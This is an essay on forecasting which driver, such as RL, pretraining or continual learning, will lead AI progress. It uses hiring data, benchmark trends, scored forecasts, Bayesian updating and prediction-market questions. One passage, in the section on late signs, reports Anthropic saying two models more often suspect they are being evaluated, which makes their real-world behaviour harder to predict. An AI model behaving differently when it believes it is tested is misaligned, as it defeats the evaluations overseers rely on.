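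Epoch AI keeps a daily archive of OpenAI's and Anthropic's job listings, which makes it possible to count new listings per month. This is a better measure than the number of open listings, because ten open RL roles in March and ten in September could be the same ten, or the company could have filled ten and posted ten more. Epoch's *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Ho, 2026) uses job advertisements to study Chinese companies.

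AI-assisted research may make hiring a less reliable sign. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* summarises an Anthropic report in which about a third of machine-learning managers said they were hiring less because of AI. The share of juniors among technical hires fell from 27% to 9%. By August, agents in the company's research organisations were working 19 hours for every human hour. Fewer research listings could therefore mean either that a laboratory has lost interest in a method or that its agents now do the work.

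Purchases are also a weak sign. Website clones cost little by a laboratory's standards, so it can buy environments in case they turn out to be useful. Company takeovers cost far more but usually have several motives. The most relevant example is SpaceX's acquisition of Cursor (OpenAI, *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, August 2026). The deal gives SpaceX a record of how programmers react to an AI agent, which would be valuable if deployment experience became a driver, but it also gives SpaceX a popular product.

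What researchers work on after leaving frontier companies shows what well-informed people think is missing. Tworek and Anil, who was one of the pretraining leads for Google's Gemini, founded Core Automation to build models that keep learning after release. Between them they had worked on RL and pretraining, but neither chose to continue with what he knew best. Transformer describes other founders who left frontier companies to work on world models or on RL without human data, and at least one start-up that won't say what it is doing.

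This evidence is hard to weigh. A researcher whose employer backs an idea has less reason to leave, so a wave of departures may mean that the big laboratories are not about to adopt the method. Reasoning models, for example, came from inside OpenAI. Insiders can also be badly wrong. In 2024, Tworek thought artificial general intelligence might arrive in 2025.

### Publication and silence

A scaling curve followed within months by an outside replication is probably the strongest public sign that a new driver works. The charts OpenAI published with o1 were an unusually good early sign, and DeepSeek's R1 paper then let others study a similar method.

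A curve comparable to the o1 chart would hold everything else fixed, cover at least two orders of magnitude, and measure something broader than the task used in training. Dyna's robot results cover three orders of magnitude, but only on the company's own tasks. The curves for synthetic data and continual learning come from small models. Cursor reports that its model improved as RL compute grew, but doesn't isolate the effect of user feedback. No candidate has met this standard yet, at least in public.

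Silence is a sign only when a lab stops publishing something it used to publish or leaves a noticeable gap. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already keep their pretraining compute secret, so we learn nothing from another model released without that figure. The redactions in METR's report on Anthropic are more interesting, since they would make sense if the company had found something worth copying. But a company preparing to sell shares has other reasons to be careful.

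### Why the signs now arrive late

Trying the latest public model is a less reliable way to learn about new abilities than it was in 2024. Mediasat reports that 1,000 Fable 5.2 agents formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, rewriting it so that a computer could check every step. An earlier research version of Claude had already done it in 11 days, so Fable improved on an ability that Anthropic already had.

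Outsiders sometimes get access to such models, but without details. The start-up Physical Superintelligence announced a new proof in quantum computing theory that it had obtained with a non-public Anthropic model. Anthropic neither confirmed nor denied that this was Fable 5.2, according to *Anthropic шокираше*, an article on the Macedonian news site Denar.mk.

Restrictions also affect the scores of released models. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable blocks risky requests, which an older Opus model then answers. Mythos lacks these blocks, and only organisations that Anthropic has vetted can use it. Newsroom America reports that Fable 5.2's results on Agents' Last Exam leave out nine tasks because of the blocks.

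AI companies don't release every model they develop. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Public comparisons therefore go straight from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, and the difference may combine two rounds of improvement. If a new method first appeared in the shelved model, outsiders would see its effect weeks late and mixed with the effects of later changes.

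Even a released model may be too strong for the tests. METR's current tasks can't clearly separate a model with a 20-hour horizon from one with a 40-hour horizon. Benchmark makers can write harder tasks, but that takes time, and a change in how progress is measured can look like a change in progress. Epoch moved the ECI to a new statistical method on 4 November, five days before Fable 5.2 came out, so comparisons between that model and older ones have to use scores recalculated by the new method.

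Models may also behave differently during tests. Denar.mk quotes Anthropic as saying that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 more often express suspicion that they are being evaluated than its other recent models do, and that this makes their behavior in real use harder to predict.

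## How well have forecasts of the next driver fared since 2025?

Forecasters have worked from the same late and partial evidence, so many of their statements are hard to score. By December 2026, forecasts of how much compute would go into RL had been fairly accurate. Warnings that progress would then slow had been less accurate, though they can only be scored against the overall pace of progress. Forecasts about continual learning contradict each other, and the sceptics have been more accurate so far.

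### The overall trend

Epoch AI found that the top score on its index, the ECI, rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. Counting only reasoning models, which first appeared in September 2024, Epoch AI gets 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. Its list of record-setting models also gives the pace in shorter periods:

| Period | Record at the start | Record at the end | Points a year |
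|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 to June 2025 | o1-mini, 136.6 | o3-pro, 147.5 | 14.6 |
| June to December 2025 | o3-pro, 147.5 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 155.1 | 15.0 |
| December 2025 to June 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 155.1 | Claude Fable 5, 162.5 | 15.0 |

The three rates are less certain than their close agreement suggests. Epoch's 90% interval for Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, and a 3-point change in its score would shift the last rate by 6 points a year. Even so, nothing in the table looks like a slowdown.

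In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the ECI, which Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, say is higher than the earlier trend for reasoning models would have predicted. Adding 14 points a year to Fable 5's score gives about 168 for the day Fable 5.2 came out, so the model was roughly five months ahead of that pace. Part of the gap may be due to the new statistical method that Epoch adopted a few days before, which Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, says gives better uncertainty estimates.

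METR's time horizons rose quickly too, until they became too long for METR to measure precisely. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later, 320 minutes, which is a doubling every 3.7 months. METR corrected its method in March, which cut recent values by up to 20%. If Opus 4.5's horizon fell by the full 20%, the doubling time would be 4.3 months. In May, METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours. When a model solves nearly all the tasks in a test, the point where its success rate falls to 50% lies beyond the longest tasks, and a few lucky or unlucky attempts can move the estimate by many hours.

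The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in May 2026 that the newest models were above the earlier trend on its cyber tasks (*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*). But hacking tasks are easy to check and replay, so this is where scaled-up RL should do best.

### Why steady growth can't identify the driver

Epoch AI calculates the ECI only from benchmark scores. According to its *Methodology*, the calculation makes no assumptions about compute, training time or release date. The index therefore can't show whether a gain came from RL, pretraining or better data. For example, if RL added 11 points and pretraining 4 in one year, and they added 5 and 10 the next, the index would rise by 15 both times.

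Something like this may have happened at OpenAI. In November 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a chart of the company's measurements of perplexity, which shows how well a base model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. In his post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz reads the chart as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. The improvement resumed with GPT-5.3 and was very large by GPT-6.2.

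GPT-4 scored 126 on the ECI and GPT-5.2 scored 153. If Mowshowitz is right, OpenAI gained those 27 points almost entirely from later stages of training and from reasoning. Pretraining then began to contribute again in early 2026, but the pace in the table above is the same before and after. Kourabi and Patel wrote in January that OpenAI had fixed its pretraining problems, and the chart is the best public evidence that they were right.

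The chart has weaknesses. OpenAI may not have corrected for a change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If a new tokenizer cuts the same page into 900 tokens instead of 1,000, each token carries more information, so an equally good model has about 11% more loss per token. Real progress could then look flat. OpenAI also used only a small amount of held-out text, and Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts it is possible.

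Even the better-documented switch of 2024 is hard to attribute. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to the data available at successive dates and checked which best predicted the following six months. On three of four measures, including the ECI and METR's horizon, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. But RL, longer reasoning and heavier spending on inference all arrived within a few months, so Epoch AI could not separate their effects. The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that RL has not focused on, though there was only about a year of earlier data to compare with.

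OpenAI doesn't separate the causes either, crediting GPT-6 Astra to bets on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment together. A single score also doesn't show where a model improved. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* found that Astra's overall score of 166 combined a record 170 in maths with 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 was ahead at 167.

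### The forecasts

| Forecast | What would count as success | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, January 2025: companies are scaling up RL spending to "hundreds of millions and billions" of dollars | The RL stage of one model costs over $100 million, and later over $1 billion | Held for $100 million, undecidable for $1 billion |
| Epoch AI, May 2025: RL compute will probably meet the frontier of training compute by 2026 | An RL stage about as large as a frontier pretraining run | Held at xAI, undecidable elsewhere |
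| Epoch AI, May 2025: progress may then slow down | The ECI rises clearly more slowly than in 2025 | Failed so far |
| Patel, June 2025: continual learning will stay unsolved for the next few years | No model learns a job by doing it, as a person does | Held so far |
| Amodei, August 2025: continual learning is not as difficult as it seems | A fairly simple method works in a released model | Undecidable |
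| Ord, October 2025: perhaps one more tenfold increase, then no more cheap RL scaling | Each further increase in RL raises the whole training bill by nearly as much | Undecidable |
| Sutskever, November 2025: the field is returning to an age of research | New methods bring more of the gains than added compute | Undecidable |
| Douglas: continual learning is solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026 | A released model keeps learning in use without losing old skills | Failed so far |
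| Douglas: robotics starts working much faster than people expect | Robots do ordinary paid work earlier than a stated forecast | Undecidable |

**Compute.** Amodei made his forecast about RL spending when, by his account, $1 million was enough for huge gains. Most of the evidence that it came true comes from xAI's Grok 4. If half of its roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP went to RL, and each FLOP cost the same as DeepSeek's did in Epoch AI's estimate ($6 million for 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP), the RL stage cost about $500 million. This estimate rests on a chart that xAI never explained, but the forecast would still hold if the estimate were off by a factor of four.

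An RL stage costing a billion dollars is harder to confirm. Epoch AI says Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026. If two-thirds of that went to research, and a tenth of the research spending went to final training runs, those runs cost about $670 million, which had to cover pretraining as well as RL for several models. A company could spend a billion dollars on one model's RL, but no public figure shows that any has.

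The trend most directly tests Epoch's forecast that progress might slow, which Epoch hedged with "may" and a caveat about better data and algorithms. The ECI's rate of growth didn't fall after xAI apparently reached parity in July 2025, or in the first half of 2026. RL may still be giving diminishing returns if OpenAI's pretraining gains made up the difference, in which case Epoch would have been right about RL but wrong about overall progress.

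Nobody outside the companies knows how much RL compute went into the 2026 models, so Ord's claim about low-compute RL can't be checked. His broader claim, that only inference scaling remains, looks wrong if OpenAI's perplexity chart can be trusted, because it shows base models improving again. OpenAI hasn't said how much of that improvement came from larger runs and how much from more efficient training. Ord doubts the chart, and if he is right, part of his argument would still hold. In the 13 months since his essay, the top ECI score has risen from 150 to 174, about as much as it rose in the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5, though this comparison mixes two editions of the index.

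Sutskever's claim on Patel's podcast is vaguer. If he meant that companies would stop relying on more compute, he was wrong, since Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. If he meant that new ideas would matter more than before, both sides can cite 2026 as support, because most of that compute goes to experiments. That second reading would have fit equally well if spending had stalled, so it doesn't help much in predicting the next driver.

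**Continual learning.** In June 2025, according to Transformer's summary, Patel claimed that continual learning would remain a major bottleneck for the next few years. Eighteen months is too short to settle that, but the evidence so far supports him. Methods that update a model's weights have mostly been tested on small models. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test whether AI systems learn from experience, and reported that they struggle to do so.

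Patel made a second forecast, which is easier to score, in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He said that laboratories would probably release something in 2026 that they called continual learning, and that the human-level version might take another 5 to 10 years. None of the main releases from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google seems to have carried that label, so he may have been slightly too optimistic. He also argued that laboratories' purchases of training environments show that they don't expect models to learn on the job soon. Anthropic was still hiring people to build environments in March 2026, so by his reasoning the laboratories hadn't changed their minds.

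Amodei gave no date and didn't say whether long contexts would count, so almost any outcome is compatible with his statement. Douglas deserves credit for naming a year. He could claim success by counting agents that keep notes and reread them, but by that standard the problem was largely solved before he made the forecast. Under a stricter reading, his forecast has a few weeks left to come true.

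**Robotics.** Douglas's other forecast has done better, though "faster than people expect" can't be scored without knowing what people expected. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. At that rate, a robot handling 1,000 parts a shift would still make about 40 mistakes that someone has to fix. Even so, this result and Generalist's 99% on selected tasks suggest a good year for robotics.

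### Expert panels and real work

The Forecasting Research Institute asks a panel of AI experts, and a group of "superforecasters" with strong records on earlier questions, to predict AI progress. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), the institute said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Underestimating progress is easy when scores rise as fast as they did on FrontierMath's hardest tier. The best score was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), an article from the Chinese outlet QbitAI. Fourteen months later, OpenAI reported 98% for GPT-6 Astra, on a version of the test that Epoch had corrected since the launch.

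People who extrapolate from benchmarks to real work seem to make the opposite mistake. Epoch AI notes that when it launched the ECI, 5 points roughly matched one doubling of METR's horizon. METR measured a horizon of 214 minutes for GPT-5, which scored 150 on the ECI. At that rate, Astra's score of 166 would mean 3.2 more doublings, or a horizon of about 33 hours.

OpenAI's own figures, from its November report on research acceleration, are much lower. The company estimates that in October its agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the code that serves models to users.

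Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses such data to argue that METR's chart, and forecasts built on it, badly overstate what AI can do at work. It adds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than those forecasts implied. Yet the same OpenAI report shows quick progress from a low base. In March, OpenAI's agents completed only 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks, and by October they were doing better than that on tasks twice as long.

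Patel had predicted roughly this pattern in December 2025, when he wrote that models were becoming more impressive at the rate optimists expected, but more useful only at the rate sceptics expected. No model passed Epoch's November test on its own staff's work, which fits his point about usefulness.

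## How can a forecaster allow for a switch before it happens?

Few of the forecasts scored above came with a probability, and most named a single driver or a single outcome. A forecaster can instead give every candidate some weight and adjust the weights as evidence comes in:

1. List the drivers and estimate the runway of each.
2. Put a probability on each one leading in two years, including "no change" and "several at once".
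3. Forecast the pace of progress in each case and combine the results.
4. Adjust the probabilities as signs appear or fail to appear.
5. Write questions about the remaining uncertainty that somebody can resolve.

Some published forecasts already treat the drivers separately. *The case for AGI by 2030* splits recent progress into pretraining, RL, longer thinking and better scaffolding, and projects each one forward. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), by a group that includes the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, extrapolates METR's time horizons, then adjusts for slower growth in compute and staff, AI speeding up research, and the possibility that each doubling of the time horizon gets easier.

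The group could trace why its forecasts had changed because the inputs are separate. With the parameters of one member, Eli Lifland, the median date for a "superhuman coder" moved from January 2027 to December 2031. Expecting less help from AI along the way accounted for two of those five years. Slower growth in compute and staff, the compute that experiments need, and new estimates of the time-horizon trend added about a year each.

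The model has no separate input for data and assumes that data improve in step with algorithms. Environments, synthetic text and robot recordings are all data, so a shortage of any of them would appear in the model as slow algorithmic progress. Partly for this reason, Lifland moved his own median forecast for full automation of coding from late 2030 to mid-2032.

### Runways

| Driver | What limits it | Runway from December 2026 |
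|---|---|---|
| RL compute growing faster than the total budget | RL catching up with pretraining | Apparently none at xAI, and elsewhere about five months for each factor of ten left |
| Total training compute growing fourfold a year | The leading companies' share of the world's chips | About four years |
| Human text for pretraining | The public stock | Between none and six years |
| AI-assisted research | Work that agents can't do, and compute for experiments | Unknown |
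| Continual learning in the weights | No proven method for large models | Not started |

The five-month figure is based on RL compute growing tenfold every four months, as in the earlier formula. A driver slows down when its runway ends, but it doesn't stop. Total compute can probably keep growing for more than two years, so larger budgets would still bring some progress if RL brought less than expected. Models without reasoning have improved by about 6 ECI points a year, which is a reasonable minimum to expect for the next two years.

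Continual learning has no growth rate to extrapolate, so a forecaster has to estimate the chance that it arrives. Kokotajlo wonders whether to treat all new paradigms this way, with some chance each year that one changes the slope of the trend.

### Which driver will lead in two years

Here, a driver leads if it accounts for more than half of the gain in capability over the previous year. If no driver does, several lead at once.

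*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* offers a rule of thumb that a trend will probably continue for about as long as it has already lasted. One formula for this gives a trend that has lasted t months a t / (t + T) chance of lasting another T months. Reasoning models have led for 27 months, so the formula gives them a 27/51, or 53%, chance of leading for another 24.

Counting past breaks gives a different estimate. If only deep learning on graphics chips (2012) and large-scale language pretraining (from 2018) count, there have been two breaks in about 20 years, which implies a 10% chance of a break each year and a 19% chance within two years. Including reasoning models as a third break raises the two-year chance to 28%. What counts as a break is subjective, so the chance that the present driver still leads in December 2028 could reasonably be anywhere from about 50% to 80%.

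A new method also takes time to go from its first demonstration to leading the field. Researchers published the Transformer in 2017, and GPT-3 came out three years later. Reasoning models were much faster, at least in public. According to Epoch AI, they took the lead within weeks of o1's release, though OpenAI had reportedly worked on them since 2023.

If the next driver takes as long to become the main one as the Transformer did, it has to be public already to lead by December 2028. If it spreads as quickly as reasoning models did, it could still be unknown outside one company. Labs adopted RL quickly partly because they could apply it to base models they already had. A method that needs a new architecture, as some designs for continual learning do, should usually take longer because it requires a new pretraining run first.

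### The pace in each case

The probabilities and rates below are invented to show the method. The rate of 7 is close to the pace before 2024, and the rate of 28 is nearly twice the present pace, roughly what METR estimated for Anthropic.

| Situation over the next two years | Probability | ECI points a year | Gain over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL and longer reasoning lead, at the present pace | 35% | 15 | 30 |
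| RL still leads but slows, and nothing replaces it | 20% | 7 | 14 |
| Larger pretraining runs lead | 20% | 14 | 28 |
| Several drivers lead at once | 10% | 18 | 36 |
| AI-assisted research speeds up all the others | 10% | 28 | 56 |
| Continual learning or an unlisted method leads | 5% | 20 | 40 |

AI-assisted research has its own row even though it mostly multiplies other drivers, because it would change the pace so much. To combine the rows, multiply each rate by its probability and add the results:

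0.35 × 15 + 0.20 × 7 + 0.20 × 14 + 0.10 × 18 + 0.10 × 28 + 0.05 × 20 ≈ 15

The average is the same 15 points a year that someone would get by extending the ECI's trend line, but the two forecasts give very different chances of an extreme outcome. Because the ECI's recent rates have been almost identical, someone extending the trend might allow a standard error of only 2 points a year. That would put the chance of a pace below 10 points at under 1% and the chance of one above 25 at practically zero, compared with 20% and 10% in the table.

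After two years, the fastest and slowest cases are 42 points apart, about as much as the index rose between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra. A company deciding how many chips to order, or a government deciding how quickly to write safety rules, has to plan for both cases, and an average of 15 doesn't show them.

Suppose another forecaster puts the chance that AI speeds up research this much at 5% instead of 10%, and moves the other 5% to the first row. Their average falls by only 0.65 points a year, which is far less than the uncertainty in a single model's score. But their chance of very fast progress halves, so comparing only the averages would miss most of the disagreement.

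The table also assumes that each situation begins immediately. If AI-assisted research took a year to reach full effect, with progress at the old pace until then, the two-year gain would be 15 + 28 = 43 points instead of 56. A forecaster who expects a long delay between a method's first demonstration and its dominance should lower the gains in the later rows.

### Why not just extend the line?

There is a good argument for extrapolating the trend, because it already includes the kind of advances that make people expect a jump. When one method runs out, laboratories move people and compute to the next best one, and progress continues at a steady rate. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has kept its pace through changes that probably included a revival of pretraining at OpenAI. Epoch also warned, based on the drivers of progress, that progress might slow after 2025, but so far it has not.

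The ECI's growth sped up after April 2024, though, from about 8 points a year to about 15. By November 2026, the old pace would have added about 21 points, while the new one would add about 39. Thinking about what drives progress would have helped forecasters allow for this change. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* pointed out that DeepSeek had spent far less on R1's RL stage than leading laboratories often spent on pretraining, so RL budgets had room to grow by a few orders of magnitude. Epoch's Ege Erdil used this to predict faster progress in 2025.

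METR's data for that year mostly support him. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt estimated that time horizons were doubling every 135 days, compared with 185 days in 2024. He also noted that the data would fit a single jump when o3 came out, followed by a return to nearly the old pace.

Forecasters who extend a trend line also have to choose which part of it to extend, and that choice depends on what they think will drive progress. Kokotajlo's median date for full automation of coding is 2029 if time horizons grow faster than exponentially, 2034 if they grow exponentially, and 2030 if they grow exponentially and double every four months or so, as they have since RL took off. He was leaning towards the view that companies had scaled RL up quickly and couldn't keep doing so, and in December 2025 he expected growth to fall back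 towards its long-run average. Growth hadn't visibly slowed a year later, but whether it will accounts for most of the four-year gap between his two exponential forecasts.

For a forecast of the top ECI score a year ahead, extending the trend line is probably good enough, and working through the drivers adds little. Further ahead, a sensible compromise is to take the average from the trend and the spread from the drivers. Drivers also matter for questions about something other than overall capability. For example, gains from longer reasoning make each use of a model more expensive, while gains from deployment experience favour companies with many users.

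### Updating on signs

The pretraining row has a probability of 20%. Suppose a new model does much better than its predecessor on tests where reasoning barely helps. A forecaster might expect this result 60% of the time if pretraining is about to lead and 20% of the time otherwise, since a company can also get it by adding new text late in training.

Imagine 100 cases like this. In 20 of them pretraining is about to lead, and the sign appears in 12. In the other 80 it appears in 16. So pretraining is about to lead in 12 of the 28 cases with the sign, or 43%. This is Bayes' rule, which is quicker to use with odds:

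new odds = old odds × (chance of the sign if true / chance of the sign if false)

The old odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 60/20 gives 0.75, which is again a probability of 43%. The probabilities in the other rows of the table shrink in proportion, assuming that the sign is equally likely in all of them. The average pace falls only slightly, from about 15.1 points a year to 14.8, because pretraining's rate is close to the average. A sign can therefore greatly change which driver seems likely to lead while barely changing the expected pace of progress.

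The absence of a sign is also evidence. If the new model shows no such improvement, the chance that pretraining is about to lead falls from 20% to 11%. Signs are easier to notice than their absence, but a forecaster who updates only when one appears will gradually overestimate the chance of a switch.

The 60% and 20% are guesses, and the only recent switch to calibrate them on is the one in 2024. With 50% and 30% instead, the same sign would raise the probability to only 29%. Because the result depends on these guesses, it helps to write them down before the sign appears, when nobody yet has a reason to adjust them.

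The easiest mistake is probably to count the same evidence twice. Three independent signs, each as strong as the one above, would raise the probability from 20% to 43%, then 69%, then 87%, but signs are rarely independent. OpenAI's perplexity chart in November suggested that its pretraining was improving again. Commentators then wrote about the chart, but a forecaster who had already seen it should hardly change their estimate after reading the commentary.

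A sign that is partly related to an earlier one counts for less than an independent sign, but it still counts. After the first sign, suppose a second appears 80% of the time if pretraining is about to lead and 60% of the time if it isn't, because a single launch tends to produce both. The odds go from 0.75 to 0.75 × 80/60 = 1, a probability of 50% instead of the 69% that an independent sign would give. So the forecaster has to ask how surprising the second sign would be to someone who had already seen the first. Much of the public evidence that AI is speeding up research has this problem, since METR's estimate and several projections by outsiders depend on Anthropic's own data.

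In a 2025 post, Greenblatt cut his probability that AI would be able to fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to about 15%. He had started the year thinking that a big RL scale-up might push METR's 50% horizon to eight hours by the summer, and it didn't. His odds fell from 0.33 to 0.18, so he treated the year's results as about half as likely if very fast progress was coming as if it wasn't. His probability for 2033 fell only from about 50% to 45%, which makes sense because a disappointing half-year is much weaker evidence about eight years than about four.

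A reader asked Greenblatt whether he was updating too much on a single model, GPT-5. Later evidence seems to support that concern. Greenblatt expected time horizons to double about every 170 days, but METR's estimates rose from 214 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025 to at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026. That is a doubling every 127 days or faster, though METR doesn't trust its measurements at that length.

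### What insiders know

In 2025, OpenAI's researchers and Anthropic's Dario Amodei were confident that they could keep scaling up reasoning models. Epoch AI gave weight to their confidence because they had direct knowledge of the next models, and it correctly concluded that o3 was very unlikely to be the limit of reasoning models. Insiders' confidence about the next six months is useful because they may have already seen the results.

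People at AI companies know less about the next five years, and they have reasons to sound confident because they are raising money and hiring. Suppose they would express confidence in a method 90% of the time if it were about to work, and 60% of the time if it weren't. Hearing them express confidence would then raise a forecaster's probability that the method is about to work from 20% to only 27%. Moving a large amount of compute to the method would be better evidence, because the company would waste that compute if it were wrong.

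Insiders also disagree in ways that match their companies' plans. Amodei has been more hopeful about continual learning than Sutskever. Sutskever runs a company that is betting on new research, and The Information reports that he expects an AI that learns as well as a person in 5 to 20 years. Amodei's company was scaling up methods that already worked. Both may be sincere, but one could have predicted much the same statements from their companies' plans.

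Private information is hard for outsiders to use. Kokotajlo wrote that he had private information pointing to somewhat faster progress, and that he would revisit his forecast within a few months. A reader can adjust only slightly in the same direction without knowing what the information is or whether other forecasters have already allowed for it.

### Questions that someone can resolve

Prediction markets let people bet on such questions, and their prices can serve as rough probabilities. People bet nearly $10 million on a single OpenAI model release in late 2025, according to The Information. Questions about what will drive AI progress get much less attention. Most are on Manifold, a site that uses play money, and some have only a few traders.

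Many forecasting questions are also too vague. In early 2025, traders on Manifold's *When will the next paradigm in LLMs (after reasoning) be released* put a combined 74% probability on dates before the end of 2026. To count, a release must be a breakthrough on the order of a near-infinite context window or an autonomous agent that developers can call from their own software. Companies were selling agents in 2025, so traders could disagree about whether the next paradigm arrived that year or still hasn't arrived.

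Forecasting questions about continual learning define it differently. Manifold's *Will there by a major breakthrough in LLM continual learning before 2027* counts a model that learns better from its context, provided the gain doesn't come from simple scaling. Its price was 40% in October 2025. Manifold's *Will a top-10 LMArena model have weight-based online learning by 2028* excludes anything that works through the context, so its price of 57% in May 2026 shouldn't be compared with the first. Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI* has an option for "a significant advance in continual learning", which its creator will judge by whether a model remembers facts and skills as a person does. One trader asked how a benchmark score could settle that.

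The same page has clearer options, such as whether METR's time horizon will exceed 20 hours, which traders put at 96%. Anyone can look up METR's figure, but METR can't reliably measure a time horizon as long as 20 hours.

Three specimens show how to do somewhat better, and what can still go wrong. The first is about the share of compute that goes to RL:

> By 31 December 2027, will OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI publish the pretraining and RL compute, in FLOP, of a model it released in 2027, with RL making up at least 50% of the total?

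Manifold's *End of pre-training era for language models* asked whether, before 2026, any frontier model would use more FLOP for fine-tuning, including RL, than for pretraining. In January 2026 its creator reopened the question for a year because nobody had found the relevant figures, and it will be void if the answer stays unclear. A question that resolves yes only if a company publishes the figures would avoid this, but its forecast would be harder to interpret. If there is a 20% chance that a company publishes, and a 70% chance that RL's share is at least half if it does, the correct forecast is 14%, which readers could mistake for pessimism about RL. It would be better to ask separately whether anyone will publish and, if someone does, what RL's share will be.

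The question's wording also has to specify the unit of compute, because RL's share of chip-hours can be several times its share of FLOP, and define where pretraining ends. Manifold's question counts synthetic data as fine-tuning if the model trains on it after ordinary text, but *K2-Horizon* mixed trillions of synthetic tokens into pretraining.

The second specimen is about a model that improves between releases:

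> Before 1 January 2028, will an outside tester find that a publicly sold model scores at least 5 percentage points higher on 1,000 new questions after 12 weeks of use, with its notes deleted and no new version released?

A company could get around the test by quietly replacing the model without changing its name. Testers can't see this from outside, so the forecasting question needs to require a public statement from the company about how it updates the weights. The test questions should also come from the work the model has been doing, since a model that learned one customer's accounting rules would not score any higher on a general exam.

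The creator of the 2028 Manifold question found a different loophole. Google already lets customers fine-tune Gemini models with small sets of extra weights. After asking traders whether doing this every day should count, the creator required updates to happen automatically during or after sessions and to build on earlier ones. A five-hour cycle like Cursor's falls between this standard and the weekly updates that the question rules out. The criteria don't require the model to get better, or the version that learns to be the one in the top ten.

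Forecasters also need to check a market's deadline, which may not match its title. Manifold's *Will a top-10 LMArena model have weight-based online learning by 2027* and the 2028 version both have a deadline of 1 January 2028 in their criteria. The 2027 market was at 25% in March 2026, so its three traders may have read only the title.

The third specimen is about a scaling curve that others can reproduce:

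> By 30 June 2028, will two groups that share no staff or data publish scaling curves for the same training method? Each curve must cover at least a hundredfold range of compute or data and be measured on tasks outside the training set, and the two slopes must be within a factor of two of each other.

The question could resolve yes too easily if both experiments were run on tiny models, where many methods look good. A minimum model size would prevent that, but if the minimum is close to the frontier, almost nobody outside the big companies can afford to produce the second curve. Someone must also judge what counts as "the same training method", since two groups rarely use identical recipes. And if a laboratory finds a method that works and keeps it secret, the question will resolve no even though the switch is already under way.
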